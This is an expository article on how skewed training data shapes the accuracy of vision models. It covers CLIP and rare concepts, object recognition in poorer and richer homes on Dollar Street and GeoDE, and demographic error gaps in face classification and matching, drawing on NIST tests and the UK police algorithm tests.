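An unbalanced training set reduces CLIP's accuracy less than an ordinary classifier's. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared how strongly accuracy on each ImageNet class correlated with that class's frequency in the training data. The correlation was weaker for CLIP, and it weakened further as the training data grew.

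Much of the difference in how CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier handle rare classes comes from what each compares a picture with during training. The ImageNet classifier scores every picture against all 1,000 classes, so when it sees a picture of a rare class, it must always rule out the common ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in its batch. In one experiment, a batch of 1,024 image-caption pairs contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. Wen and colleagues suggest that this keeps many of the common classes from competing with a rare one.

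An ordinary classifier became much less biased towards common classes when it was given a random subset of the classes at each training step. Its bias fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained with simple captions such as "a photo of a dog". Subsets of about 100 classes worked best. More descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts beyond those in the test made CLIP itself more robust.

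This protection has limits. Wen and colleagues took a set of about 450,000 images and cut some classes to one training image or none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this set failed on those classes too. It did much better with a text network taken from a larger CLIP model, but that network had already learned from a huge collection of captions, which probably mentioned the missing classes.

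The correlation for individual classes can be weak even though Udandarao and colleagues found a clear trend, because they averaged accuracy over many concepts of similar frequency. Averaging removes most of the variation between concepts, so frequency can predict the average accuracy of a thousand rare concepts well but the accuracy of any one of them poorly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their simple method of counting classes makes mistakes, which would weaken the correlation.

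In CLIP models trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs, the classes with the lowest accuracy were well separated from most others and were confused mainly with a few close neighbours. More training images won't fix all of these errors, because some come from overlapping ImageNet classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Rare things and rare names

An object can be common in the training data under a different name from the one in the user's prompt. ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", but "ATM" appears about ten times as often in the captions of LAION-400M. A zero-shot classifier given the prompt "a photo of a cash machine" may miss a machine that it would recognise as an ATM.

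Parashar and colleagues counted each concept under all its common names. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name and searched the captions for every one. They then used another language model, Llama 2, to remove captions about something else. In a search for tigers, for example, it removed captions about tiger sharks or the golfer Tiger Woods. The method counts only captions, so it misses things that appear in a picture but not in its caption.

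Replacing each class name with its most frequent synonym raised the average accuracy of a CLIP model on eight test sets from 62.6% to 66.0%, without further training. On a set of flower species, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6%, but on ImageNet it rose only from 62.9% to 63.6%.

The rarest fifth of the classes benefited most. Their average accuracy across nine test sets rose from 52.5% to 56.9%, while the other classes' average rose from 65.7% to 67.8%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 13.2 points to 10.9, so names were part of the problem, but most of the gap remained.

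Scores on "Let It Wag!" may also have been lowered by its use of less common names for some concepts. It includes the bank swallow, which caption writers more often call a sand martin, and the thorn apple, which they more often call datura. Less common names cause errors in image generators too. When Parashar and colleagues asked SD-XL for a thorn apple, it drew an apple with thorns, but it drew the right flower when they used "datura".

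### Has the model already seen the test domain?

Training data may also include many pictures of an object but few in a particular style. CLIP became known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings much better than networks trained on ImageNet, which contains mostly photographs. This may be because CLIP learned what objects look like in any style, or because its training data contained plenty of sketches and paintings.

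*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared several possible causes of this robustness, including the captions and the training objective, and concluded that the mix of training images was the main cause. It did not identify which property of the mix mattered.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined whether CLIP generalizes well because its training data contains near-copies of test images. About 3.1% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test set had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no similar training picture.

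The researchers then removed the advantage that LAION had over ImageNet:

1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. They deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the sketch.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on what was left, together with the ImageNet pictures.

This removed about 8.3 million of 201 million pictures. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, would be expected to get roughly 14% of the sketches right. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. The same procedure hardly changed accuracy on ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds.

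However, the procedure removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled a test sketch. Many sketches of other things stayed in the training data, so the model could still learn how sketches in general relate to photographs.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed a whole domain from CLIP's training data. The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and used it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained only on these images did significantly worse on renditions. The researchers concluded that CLIP's earlier success came from having renditions in its training data rather than from an inherent ability to handle new domains. Together with the previous experiment, this suggests that CLIP needs to train on some images in a style, but not on close matches to the test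 pictures.

### Rare combinations of common things

A model that could combine what it had learned would need fewer pictures of rare combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on pictures of objects that never appeared together in its training data. How often each object appeared in that data accurately predicted CLIP's performance, which suggests that CLIP can recognise familiar objects in new combinations.

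The company still matters, though. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how often two concepts appear together in LAION-400M captions with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If "cat" and "sofa" each appeared in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they actually appeared together in 0.1%, the ratio would be 10 and the PMI positive. A negative PMI means that two concepts appear together less often than they would by chance.

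The researchers generated pictures from 200,000 pairs of concepts, each including an ImageNet class. CLIP's accuracy rose with PMI, with a correlation of 0.99 and a gap of 18 points between low- and high-PMI pairs. A correlation that high must be between averages, since CLIP's answer for a single picture is either right or wrong. PMI already accounts for how often each concept appears separately, so the result suggests that a familiar object is harder to recognise when it's shown with something it rarely appears with.

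*Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026) found a similar pattern in video. It tested how well a model could find first-person videos that matched a description made of a verb and a noun. Mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how high the right videos rank, was 24.30 for verb–noun pairs that occurred in training and 14.92 for pairs that did not. Among the pairs that occurred in training, performance rose with the logarithm of the pair's frequency, even after controlling for how common the verb and noun were separately.

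### Can better data flatten the line?

Curation includes any choice about which pairs to keep, from dropping captions that aren't in English to limiting the number for each search term. Curated data tended to go with better worst-group accuracy in the comparison of 194 models by Sarridis and colleagues, and it seems to help with rare concepts too. Udandarao and colleagues list these results for one type of network, ViT-B/16:

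| Training set | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original CLIP data | 68.34% | 37.85% | 30.49 points |
| LAION-400M | 67.02% | 39.13% | 27.89 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 70.80% | 46.50% | 24.30 |
| DataComp | 73.48% | 52.89% | 20.59 |
| DataComp-DFN | 76.24% | 56.59% | 19.65 |
| SynthCI-30M | 30.67% | 9.15% | 21.52 |

MetaCLIP-400M is about the same size as LAION-400M, but its makers searched for 500,000 phrases and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. A model trained on it scored 3.8 points higher on ImageNet and 7.4 points higher on "Let It Wag!" than one trained on LAION-400M. The dataset was still unbalanced because the web has too few pictures of many things. Parashar and colleagues note that more than half of the phrases had fewer than 50 pairs.

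*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that changes how often a model sees each picture during training, so that rare concepts appear more often. When trained on LAION-400M, a model using this method beat two other efficient training methods by 5.7 and 6.1 points on "Let It Wag!", with comparable accuracy on ImageNet.

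These gains may come from showing rare concepts more often, which would move them further along the same line without changing its slope. At the LAION-400M models' slope of 6 points per tenfold increase, ten times as many pictures of a concept would account for a 6-point gain. To find out whether the line has become flatter, researchers would have to count the pictures of each concept in the new training set, including repeats, and fit the line again.

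Synthetic pictures could in principle supply more examples of rare concepts, but the model trained on SynthCI-30M scored only 9.15% on "Let It Wag!", and the logarithmic trend persisted in that set. Image generators also have trouble with the concepts that most need extra pictures. Udandarao and colleagues used three generators to make pictures of the 25 rarest concepts in their test set and 25 common ones, then searched a gallery of real photographs for the closest match to each picture. The match showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts.

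Retrieval has had mixed results. Parashar and colleagues searched LAION-400M for up to 500 pictures of each concept, trained a new last layer on them and combined it with the zero-shot classifier. On ImageNet, the method cut the gap between the rarest fifth of the classes and the rest from 9.6 points to 8.9. But across the nine test sets, it widened the gap from 13.2 points to 16.5, because common classes gained 6.8 points and rare ones only 3.5. A likely reason is that LAION-400M had fewer good pictures of the rare classes to retrieve.

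No one seems to have refitted the line for the leading vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Their developers rarely publish the training data, so outside researchers can test these models on rare concepts but can't count how often the concepts occurred in training.

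## Household objects from poorer and richer homes

Soap and stoves are common almost everywhere, but the pictures of them in image datasets come mostly from a few rich countries. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) looked up where the Flickr photographs in ImageNet and two other collections came from, and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations. They then tested how well image-recognition services could name everyday objects in homes with different incomes.

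### Six systems and 264 homes

The photographs came from Dollar Street, a project that documents everyday life at different income levels. DeVries and colleagues used 20,455 of its photographs in 117 classes, mostly household objects and rooms, from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each photograph comes with the family's monthly consumption in US dollars, adjusted for local prices.

The researchers tested the image recognition services that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai offered in February 2019, along with a ResNet-101 trained on public data. Each service has its own vocabulary, so people judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the Dollar Street label. The judges all lived in the United States, which may have influenced what they accepted, though the researchers thought the effect was very small.

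Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

Poorer homes are concentrated in certain countries, so the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes could in principle reflect differences between countries. To check this, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 images from India alone. Accuracy still tended to rise with income. However, the study's 20,000 photographs come from only a few hundred homes, with an average of 77 per home. Many show the same rooms in the same light, so all of these figures are less precise than 20,000 independent cases would allow.

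### Why a service mistakes soap for cheese

One of the photographs shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labeled it as food, with guesses including "cheese", "bread", "burger" and "turmeric". For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, the commercial services came closer, but mostly with labels related to the bathroom ("sink", "faucet", "toilet" and "bathroom accessory"). Only IBM's service listed "soap dispenser".

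One possible cause is the form of the soap. The guesses suggest that the Nepalese soap looked like a block of food and the British soap came in a dispenser. A network trained on few images of plain bars of soap would have trouble recognizing the Nepalese soap, just as a network trained on other apes has trouble recognizing a gorilla.

The surroundings may also matter. A sink is evidence for soap, just as water was evidence for a waterbird, and a home without a bathroom lacks that cue. DeVries and colleagues also mention toothbrushes photographed outside bathrooms. Their evidence came from looking at examples, so it can't show which cause matters more. Separating the two would require photographing the same bar of soap beside a bathroom sink and on a kitchen table, then doing the same with a dispenser.

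A third cause is that dataset makers usually search the web with English words, so they would miss a picture captioned only with the Hindi word for soap. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for words such as "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, and the two sets of pictures looked clearly different.

Dollar Street's English labels don't always name the object in the picture. Some pictures labelled "refrigerators" show pots that poorer families use to keep things cool, so a system that correctly answers "pot" is marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI models to name the object in each picture and found that an average of 38.25% of the images didn't match their label. One of these, labelled "toothpaste", shows charcoal that people in a Malawian home used to clean their teeth. The 38.25% may be too high, because the models could have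 misidentified some objects.

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) report in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* that human annotators disagreed with the labels of 18.1% of the roughly 14,000 images they examined. When the researchers showed the disputed images to more people, those from the region where the picture was taken rejected the label about as often (49.1%) as people from elsewhere (46.8%). Some of the income gap probably comes from disputed labels rather than from failures to recognise the object.

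### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Most later studies use a larger release of Dollar Street, often together with GeoDE, a collection that Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built to cover the world's regions more evenly.

| | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 38,479 | 61,940 |
| Classes | 289 | 40 |
| Where | 63 countries in four regions | six regions, mainly 19 countries |
| Who took the pictures | professional and volunteer photographers | more than 4,500 paid workers |
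| What it is best suited to compare | incomes | regions |

Dollar Street covers homes with incomes from about $27 to $19,671 a month, but its images are spread very unevenly across countries and income levels. It has 45 images from Canada and 4,704 from India. In the version that Gustafson and colleagues used, Africa has 2,141 images from low-income homes and 280 from high-income ones, while Europe has none from low-income homes. Comparing Europe with Africa on Dollar Street therefore also means comparing richer homes with poorer ones. Accounts differ on who took the pictures, and Gustafson and colleagues write that the households uploaded them.

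For GeoDE, the researchers paid people through Appen, a company that hires online workers, to take new photographs of specified objects. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture. These rules remove many differences in photographic quality but also exclude dark or crowded rooms. Workers needed a phone and the company's app, so the poorest homes are probably missing.

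GeoDE has similar numbers of images from each region, but not from each country. *GeoDiv* (2026) counted the GeoDE images of ten kinds of object and found 2,018 from Nigeria, 623 from the United Kingdom and none from India or the United States. GeoDE's class definitions also leave gaps. After receiving too few pictures of stoves, its researchers told workers that a stove was any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, which excludes wood and charcoal stoves.

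### Did progress on ImageNet narrow the gap?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models, from early ImageNet networks to large CLIP models. For each test set, they plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of points gained on the test for every point gained on ImageNet:

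| Test set | Slope | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of ImageNet classes) | 1.18 | 37.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (drawings and other artwork) | 1.50 | 73.4 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 |
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 18.9 |

Models improved more than twice as fast on the ImageNet-style tests as on Dollar Street. Bad labels could explain part of this gap, because a better model scores no higher on a picture of a pot labelled "refrigerator". They are unlikely to explain all of it, since progress was also slower on GeoDE, where workers photographed objects to match a given label.

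The gap between regions did not close either. On Dollar Street, ResNets were on average 14.5 points more accurate on European images than on African ones, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points. On GeoDE the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Accuracy on Dollar Street improved for both regions, but almost twice as fast for Europe. On GeoDE the rates were much closer, and a better ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap.

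Richards and colleagues also report that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best, but this comparison exaggerates the trend, because a model that gets very little right anywhere can't have a large gap between regions. The rise from 14.5 to 17.0 points between ordinary ImageNet networks and CLIP is a better guide.

### Keeping only English captions

Developers of vision-language models have often discarded every image whose caption is not in English. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured the effect of this on SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP. They trained it on three versions of the same web collection: one with English captions only, one with captions in all languages, and one with all captions machine-translated into English. Every model trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, and the results are averages over three models per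 version:

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

The English-only models did best on ImageNet and worst on the other three tests. They tended to confuse foreign landmarks with similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, they confused the Milad Tower in Iran with the CN Tower in Canada.

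Average accuracy on Dollar Street differed only slightly between the two sets of captions, but it differed more between income groups. With English captions only, accuracy was 29.9% for homes with up to $200 a month and 62.4% for those with $1,998 or more, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated captions from all languages, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose most for the poorer homes and fell somewhat for images from North America and Europe.

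Accuracy on a standard test can rise while accuracy on pictures from poorer homes falls, because the two sets contain different pictures. Every training set had the same number of picture-caption pairs, so keeping only English captions replaced pictures from the rest of the world with more from English-speaking countries. Suppose this raises accuracy by 3 points on Western pictures and lowers it by 6 on all others. Overall accuracy would rise by 2.1 points on a test with 90% Western pictures (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6) and fall by 3.75 on a test with 25% (0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 6). Most ImageNet pictures come from a few Western countries, so a developer who checks only ImageNet would conclude that the filter helps.

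Quality filters can have a similar effect. They usually keep the pairs whose picture and caption match best according to another model. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that such filtering improved results on Western-oriented tests but made them worse on Dollar Street.

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by training on global data first and English data afterwards. When Pouget and colleagues used the translated global data for the first five-sixths of training and English data for the rest, ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, almost the same as with English data alone. Accuracy on landmarks was 45.9%, about two points higher than with English data alone but well below the 49.5% of a model trained only on the global data.

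### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Models that match images to text, like CLIP, still have a large accuracy gap between income levels. For its multilingual models, *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the largest difference on Dollar Street is roughly 28 to 33 points, depending on the model, which is only slightly smaller than for the original SigLIP. Training on more languages has therefore not been enough to close the gap.

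DeVries and colleagues counted a service as correct if people accepted any of its five answers, which it gave in its own words. These later tests require a model to choose the right label from a fixed list, so the difference in results doesn't mean that the gap has tripled since 2019.

*STAMP* (2026) describes a method for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar images. On a set of 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, the models that the method ranked higher were more accurate for every income group, but their accuracy rose by more percentage points for richer homes. The gains were roughly proportional to each group's accuracy, which widens the gap between groups. For example, if accuracy rises by a fifth for everyone, a poorer group goes from 30% to 36% and a richer one from 60% to 72%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 36. The set leaves out the poorest homes, since it only covers incomes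 from $210 to $1,841 a month.

There appear to be no comparable figures for the general-purpose chat models of 2026. They may well do better, as some did on rotated objects, but a high average score could still hide a gap between poorer and richer homes.

### Adding images, languages or words

Several changes have narrowed the gap by a measurable amount:

| Change | Gap measured | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
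| New last layer trained on Dollar Street | Europe–Africa, Dollar Street | 11.7 points |
| The same | Europe–Africa, GeoDE | 3.2 |
| GeoDE images in place of most ImageNet images | Europe–Africa, GeoDE | 3.9 |
| Translated captions from all languages | richest–poorest, Dollar Street | 5.1 |
| Prompts that describe an object's use, CLIP | higher–lower incomes, Dollar Street | 6 |
| The same, SigLIP 2 | higher–lower incomes, Dollar Street | 11 |

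The rows use different models and measures, so small differences between them mean little. Richards and colleagues achieved the largest reduction. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on Dollar Street images. Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa fell from 17.1 points to 5.5.

A gain of 53 points is too large to come from regional coverage alone. The new layer could also learn how Dollar Street uses its labels, such as "refrigerators" for pots. The result on GeoDE is more convincing, because the network had not trained on any GeoDE images. Accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

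Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the training set at 38,353 images but replaced 29,820 ImageNet pictures with pictures from GeoDE. Accuracy on GeoDE's test set rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for African images and from 69.9% to 90.0% for European images. Since Europe also gained about 20 points, about 20 of the 24 points gained in Africa probably come from training on pictures taken under the same instructions as the test set, rather than from anything specific to Africa.

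The new images also helped on a different collection, Dollar Street, raising average accuracy on the 13 classes it shares with GeoDE from 60% to 69%. But accuracy on stoves fell from 89% to 85%, possibly because GeoDE's definition of a stove leaves out the wood and charcoal stoves that appear in poorer homes. New photographs are also expensive compared with web images. Those in GeoDE cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

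Changing the prompt takes much less work because it requires no training. A user might name the country or income level, as in "a photo of a stove in a low-income home in Burundi". Nwatu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding context to prompts improved retrieval for underrepresented data. In their own experiments, they instead replaced the object's name with a description of its use, so that "bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep", which also fits a straw mat.

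Each prompt's score was the share of correct pictures among its top matches, counting as many matches as Dollar Street had pictures of the object. When prompts described an object's use, the gap in this score between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, but CLIP's overall score fell. When asked for an object that cleans dishes, CLIP often retrieved pictures of the dishes. Combining the name and the use, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", raised scores for poorer homes and lowered them only slightly for richer ones. These results don't measure how much naming a country or income level would help.

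### Are the photographs from poorer homes harder?

The pictures from poorer homes might be darker or more cluttered, in which case a model could fail on them even if its training data covered those homes well. Gustafson and colleagues tested this by asking annotators how each picture differed from three typical pictures of the same class. The annotators could choose from 16 factors, including pose, texture, lighting and whether something blocked the view. The researchers then calculated how much more common each factor was among a model's errors than among all the pictures:

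$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

In pictures from low-income homes, texture had the highest error ratio of any factor for CLIP, at 1.7. A factor would have this ratio if annotators marked it on 10% of all pictures and 27% of the misclassified ones. Blocked views and darker lighting were also among the factors most strongly linked to CLIP's errors in these homes. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy.

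The objection is therefore partly right, since a dark picture or a blocked view can make any object harder to recognise. Texture, however, may belong to the object itself. Annotators marked texture as distinctive in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes, and floors and ceilings were among the classes where it differed most. Accuracy also fell about three times as much in classes whose pictures differed most between incomes as in classes whose pictures differed least.

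These comparisons depend on which pictures count as typical. For most classes, the researchers chose the three pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. A texture therefore counts as unusual in this study partly because it differs from those that networks already recognise well.

The rules for GeoDE required photographs to be well lit and unobstructed. CLIP was right on 85.8% of its European images and 78.7% of its African ones. If workers in both regions followed the rules, dark or obstructed photographs can't explain this gap of 7.1 points. The gap is much smaller than those on Dollar Street, which suggests that photographic conditions may explain part of the Dollar Street gaps, although GeoDE also has fewer classes and probably fewer poor homes.

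Retraining the last layer on Dollar Street reduced the gap between Europe and Africa from 17.1 points to 5.5, so unrecognisable photographs cannot explain most of the original gap. The new layer may also have learned to recognise objects in dark kitchens, in which case poor lighting would be another condition the original training data hardly covered.

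## Faces: unequal error rates and the test of balanced data

Most public face datasets include far more faces from some groups of people than from others, and face software makes more errors on some groups than on others. Researchers have tested whether the imbalance causes the unequal error rates by training the same network on different mixes of faces. In these tests, training on equal shares of each group has usually failed to produce equal error rates.

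### Classifying one face and matching two

In gender classification, as in the tasks in the earlier sections, a network takes one photograph and picks a label from a fixed list. Face matching cannot work this way, because the system has to handle people who were not in its training data. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the usual method in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. A network converts each photograph into a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity, and a program computes a similarity score from two lists. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person.

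A false match links photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photographs of the same person. On a phone, a missed match makes the owner try again, while a false match unlocks it for a stranger. In a police search, a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect. Raising the threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

Nearly all systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so a small difference in scores between groups can cause a large difference in false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The false match rate at threshold *T* is then

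$$\text{FMR} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With an invented threshold of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a group with a mean score of 0.30 has about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. A group with a mean of 0.35 has 23, and one with a mean of 0.40 has 135, or 43 times as many as the first.

A shift in the mean score changes the rate of missed matches less sharply, because missed matches are usually less rare. If pairs of photographs of the same person have a mean score of 0.90 and the same spread, the system misses 2.3% of them. Lowering the mean by 0.05 roughly triples this, to 6.7%.

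Searching a database adds chances of error. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search through *N* photographs returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *f* is one in ten million, this probability is 1.8% for 180,000 photographs and 85% for 19 million. The formula does not apply to some search programs, which do not compare the photographs one by one.

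### Gender Shades and the retest

The best-known study of unequal errors on faces, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined gender classification. Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at who appeared in two existing test sets, IJB-A and Adience. They sorted people by sex and by skin type, using dermatologists' six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

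They then built a more even test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden:

| Test set | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

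On the new set, where random guessing would give a 50% error rate, three commercial classifiers had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

A gap of this size could easily have gone unnoticed on an older test set. A classifier that misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in Adience and 0.8% of everybody else would have an overall error rate of only 3.3%.

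The table describes test sets, however, and the companies had not published their training sets. *Gender Shades* therefore showed which people the classifiers failed on, but not why. About 97% of the darker-skinned people in the new set came from the three African parliaments, so differences between countries in hairstyle, dress or photography could also have contributed to the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru limited this problem by using official portraits, which have similar poses and lighting.

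*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' later systems on the same portraits. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The retest showed that developers could remove much of the gap quickly, but again it did not show how they had done it. They might have added training images of darker-skinned women or changed something else, and by then they knew which test to expect.

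Grother and colleagues object that people often cite such results as evidence about face matching, which *Gender Shades* did not test. Its error rates cannot be used to estimate how often a police search will return the wrong person.

### False matches in NIST's tests

Grother and colleagues work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-matching algorithms that developers submit. For the 2019 report they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots, portraits from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers at the border.

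False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the application portraits, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false matches and people from Eastern Europe the fewest. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

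The size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so the gap is not inherent to face matching.

NIST's later *FRTE Demographics* tables, dated March 2025, compare false match rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Each rate comes from pairs of different people in the same group. This is a harder test than pairing people at random, because a young woman is rarely mistaken for an old man. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons give a false match overall, then divides the highest group rate by the lowest. A group with hardly any false matches can make this ratio very large, so the tables also compare the highest rate with the average.

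In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences persisted in NIST's latest results.

### The algorithms developed in China

A result from 2019 points to training data as a cause of the unequal error rates. Most algorithms had high false match rates on East Asian faces, but several developed in China had low ones. If East Asian faces resembled one another more than other faces do, these algorithms should have confused them too.

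A plausible explanation is that the Chinese developers trained on far more East Asian faces. A matching network learns which details distinguish the people in its training set. If most of them are European, it may learn to rely on details that vary more among Europeans than among East Asians. The network would then give two different East Asian people similar lists of numbers, and therefore a high score. NIST also names underrepresentation in the training data as a possible cause of such a shift in scores.

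But NIST tested finished algorithms and did not control how they were trained. The Chinese developers may also have used different network designs, or tested their systems mainly on East Asian faces and kept the versions that did well. Anatomy alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in error rates. The comparison is consistent with an effect of training data, but it can't separate that effect from these other possible causes.

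Women had a higher false match rate than men across algorithms and datasets, with no such reversal. This suggests a cause that the developers' choices of data had not removed.

### The algorithm British police use

In December 2025 the British government published tests that the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, had run on two algorithms. The first was Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which police use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, officers run about 25,000 searches a month through roughly 19 million photographs taken at police stations.

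The laboratory recruited 401 people, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets, and photographed them in several settings. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal shares of men and women from three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the database also held a photograph of the person. In another 3,914 it did not, so any result above the threshold was a false match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these rates:

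| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The widely reported figures of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people apply only at a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold, the rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Nearly all of that difference came from Black people, among whom the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, though chance could explain this. The Asian group covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so its figures are not comparable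 with NIST's for East Asia.

Dividing 5.5 by 0.04 gives a ratio of about 138, which is too precise because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself. This would happen if only one of the 168 white participants had any false matches. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls to 4.4, but the difference grows from 5.5 to 39.4 percentage points. Someone who reported only the ratio would conclude that lowering the threshold made the system fairer.

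The laboratory did not name the threshold that police use. The Home Office writes that at the police setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the test, a threshold of 0.80 achieved this in 99.0% of searches and lower thresholds did so more often, so the police setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. If it is lower, the table's false match rates for 0.80 are lower than the rates at the police setting.

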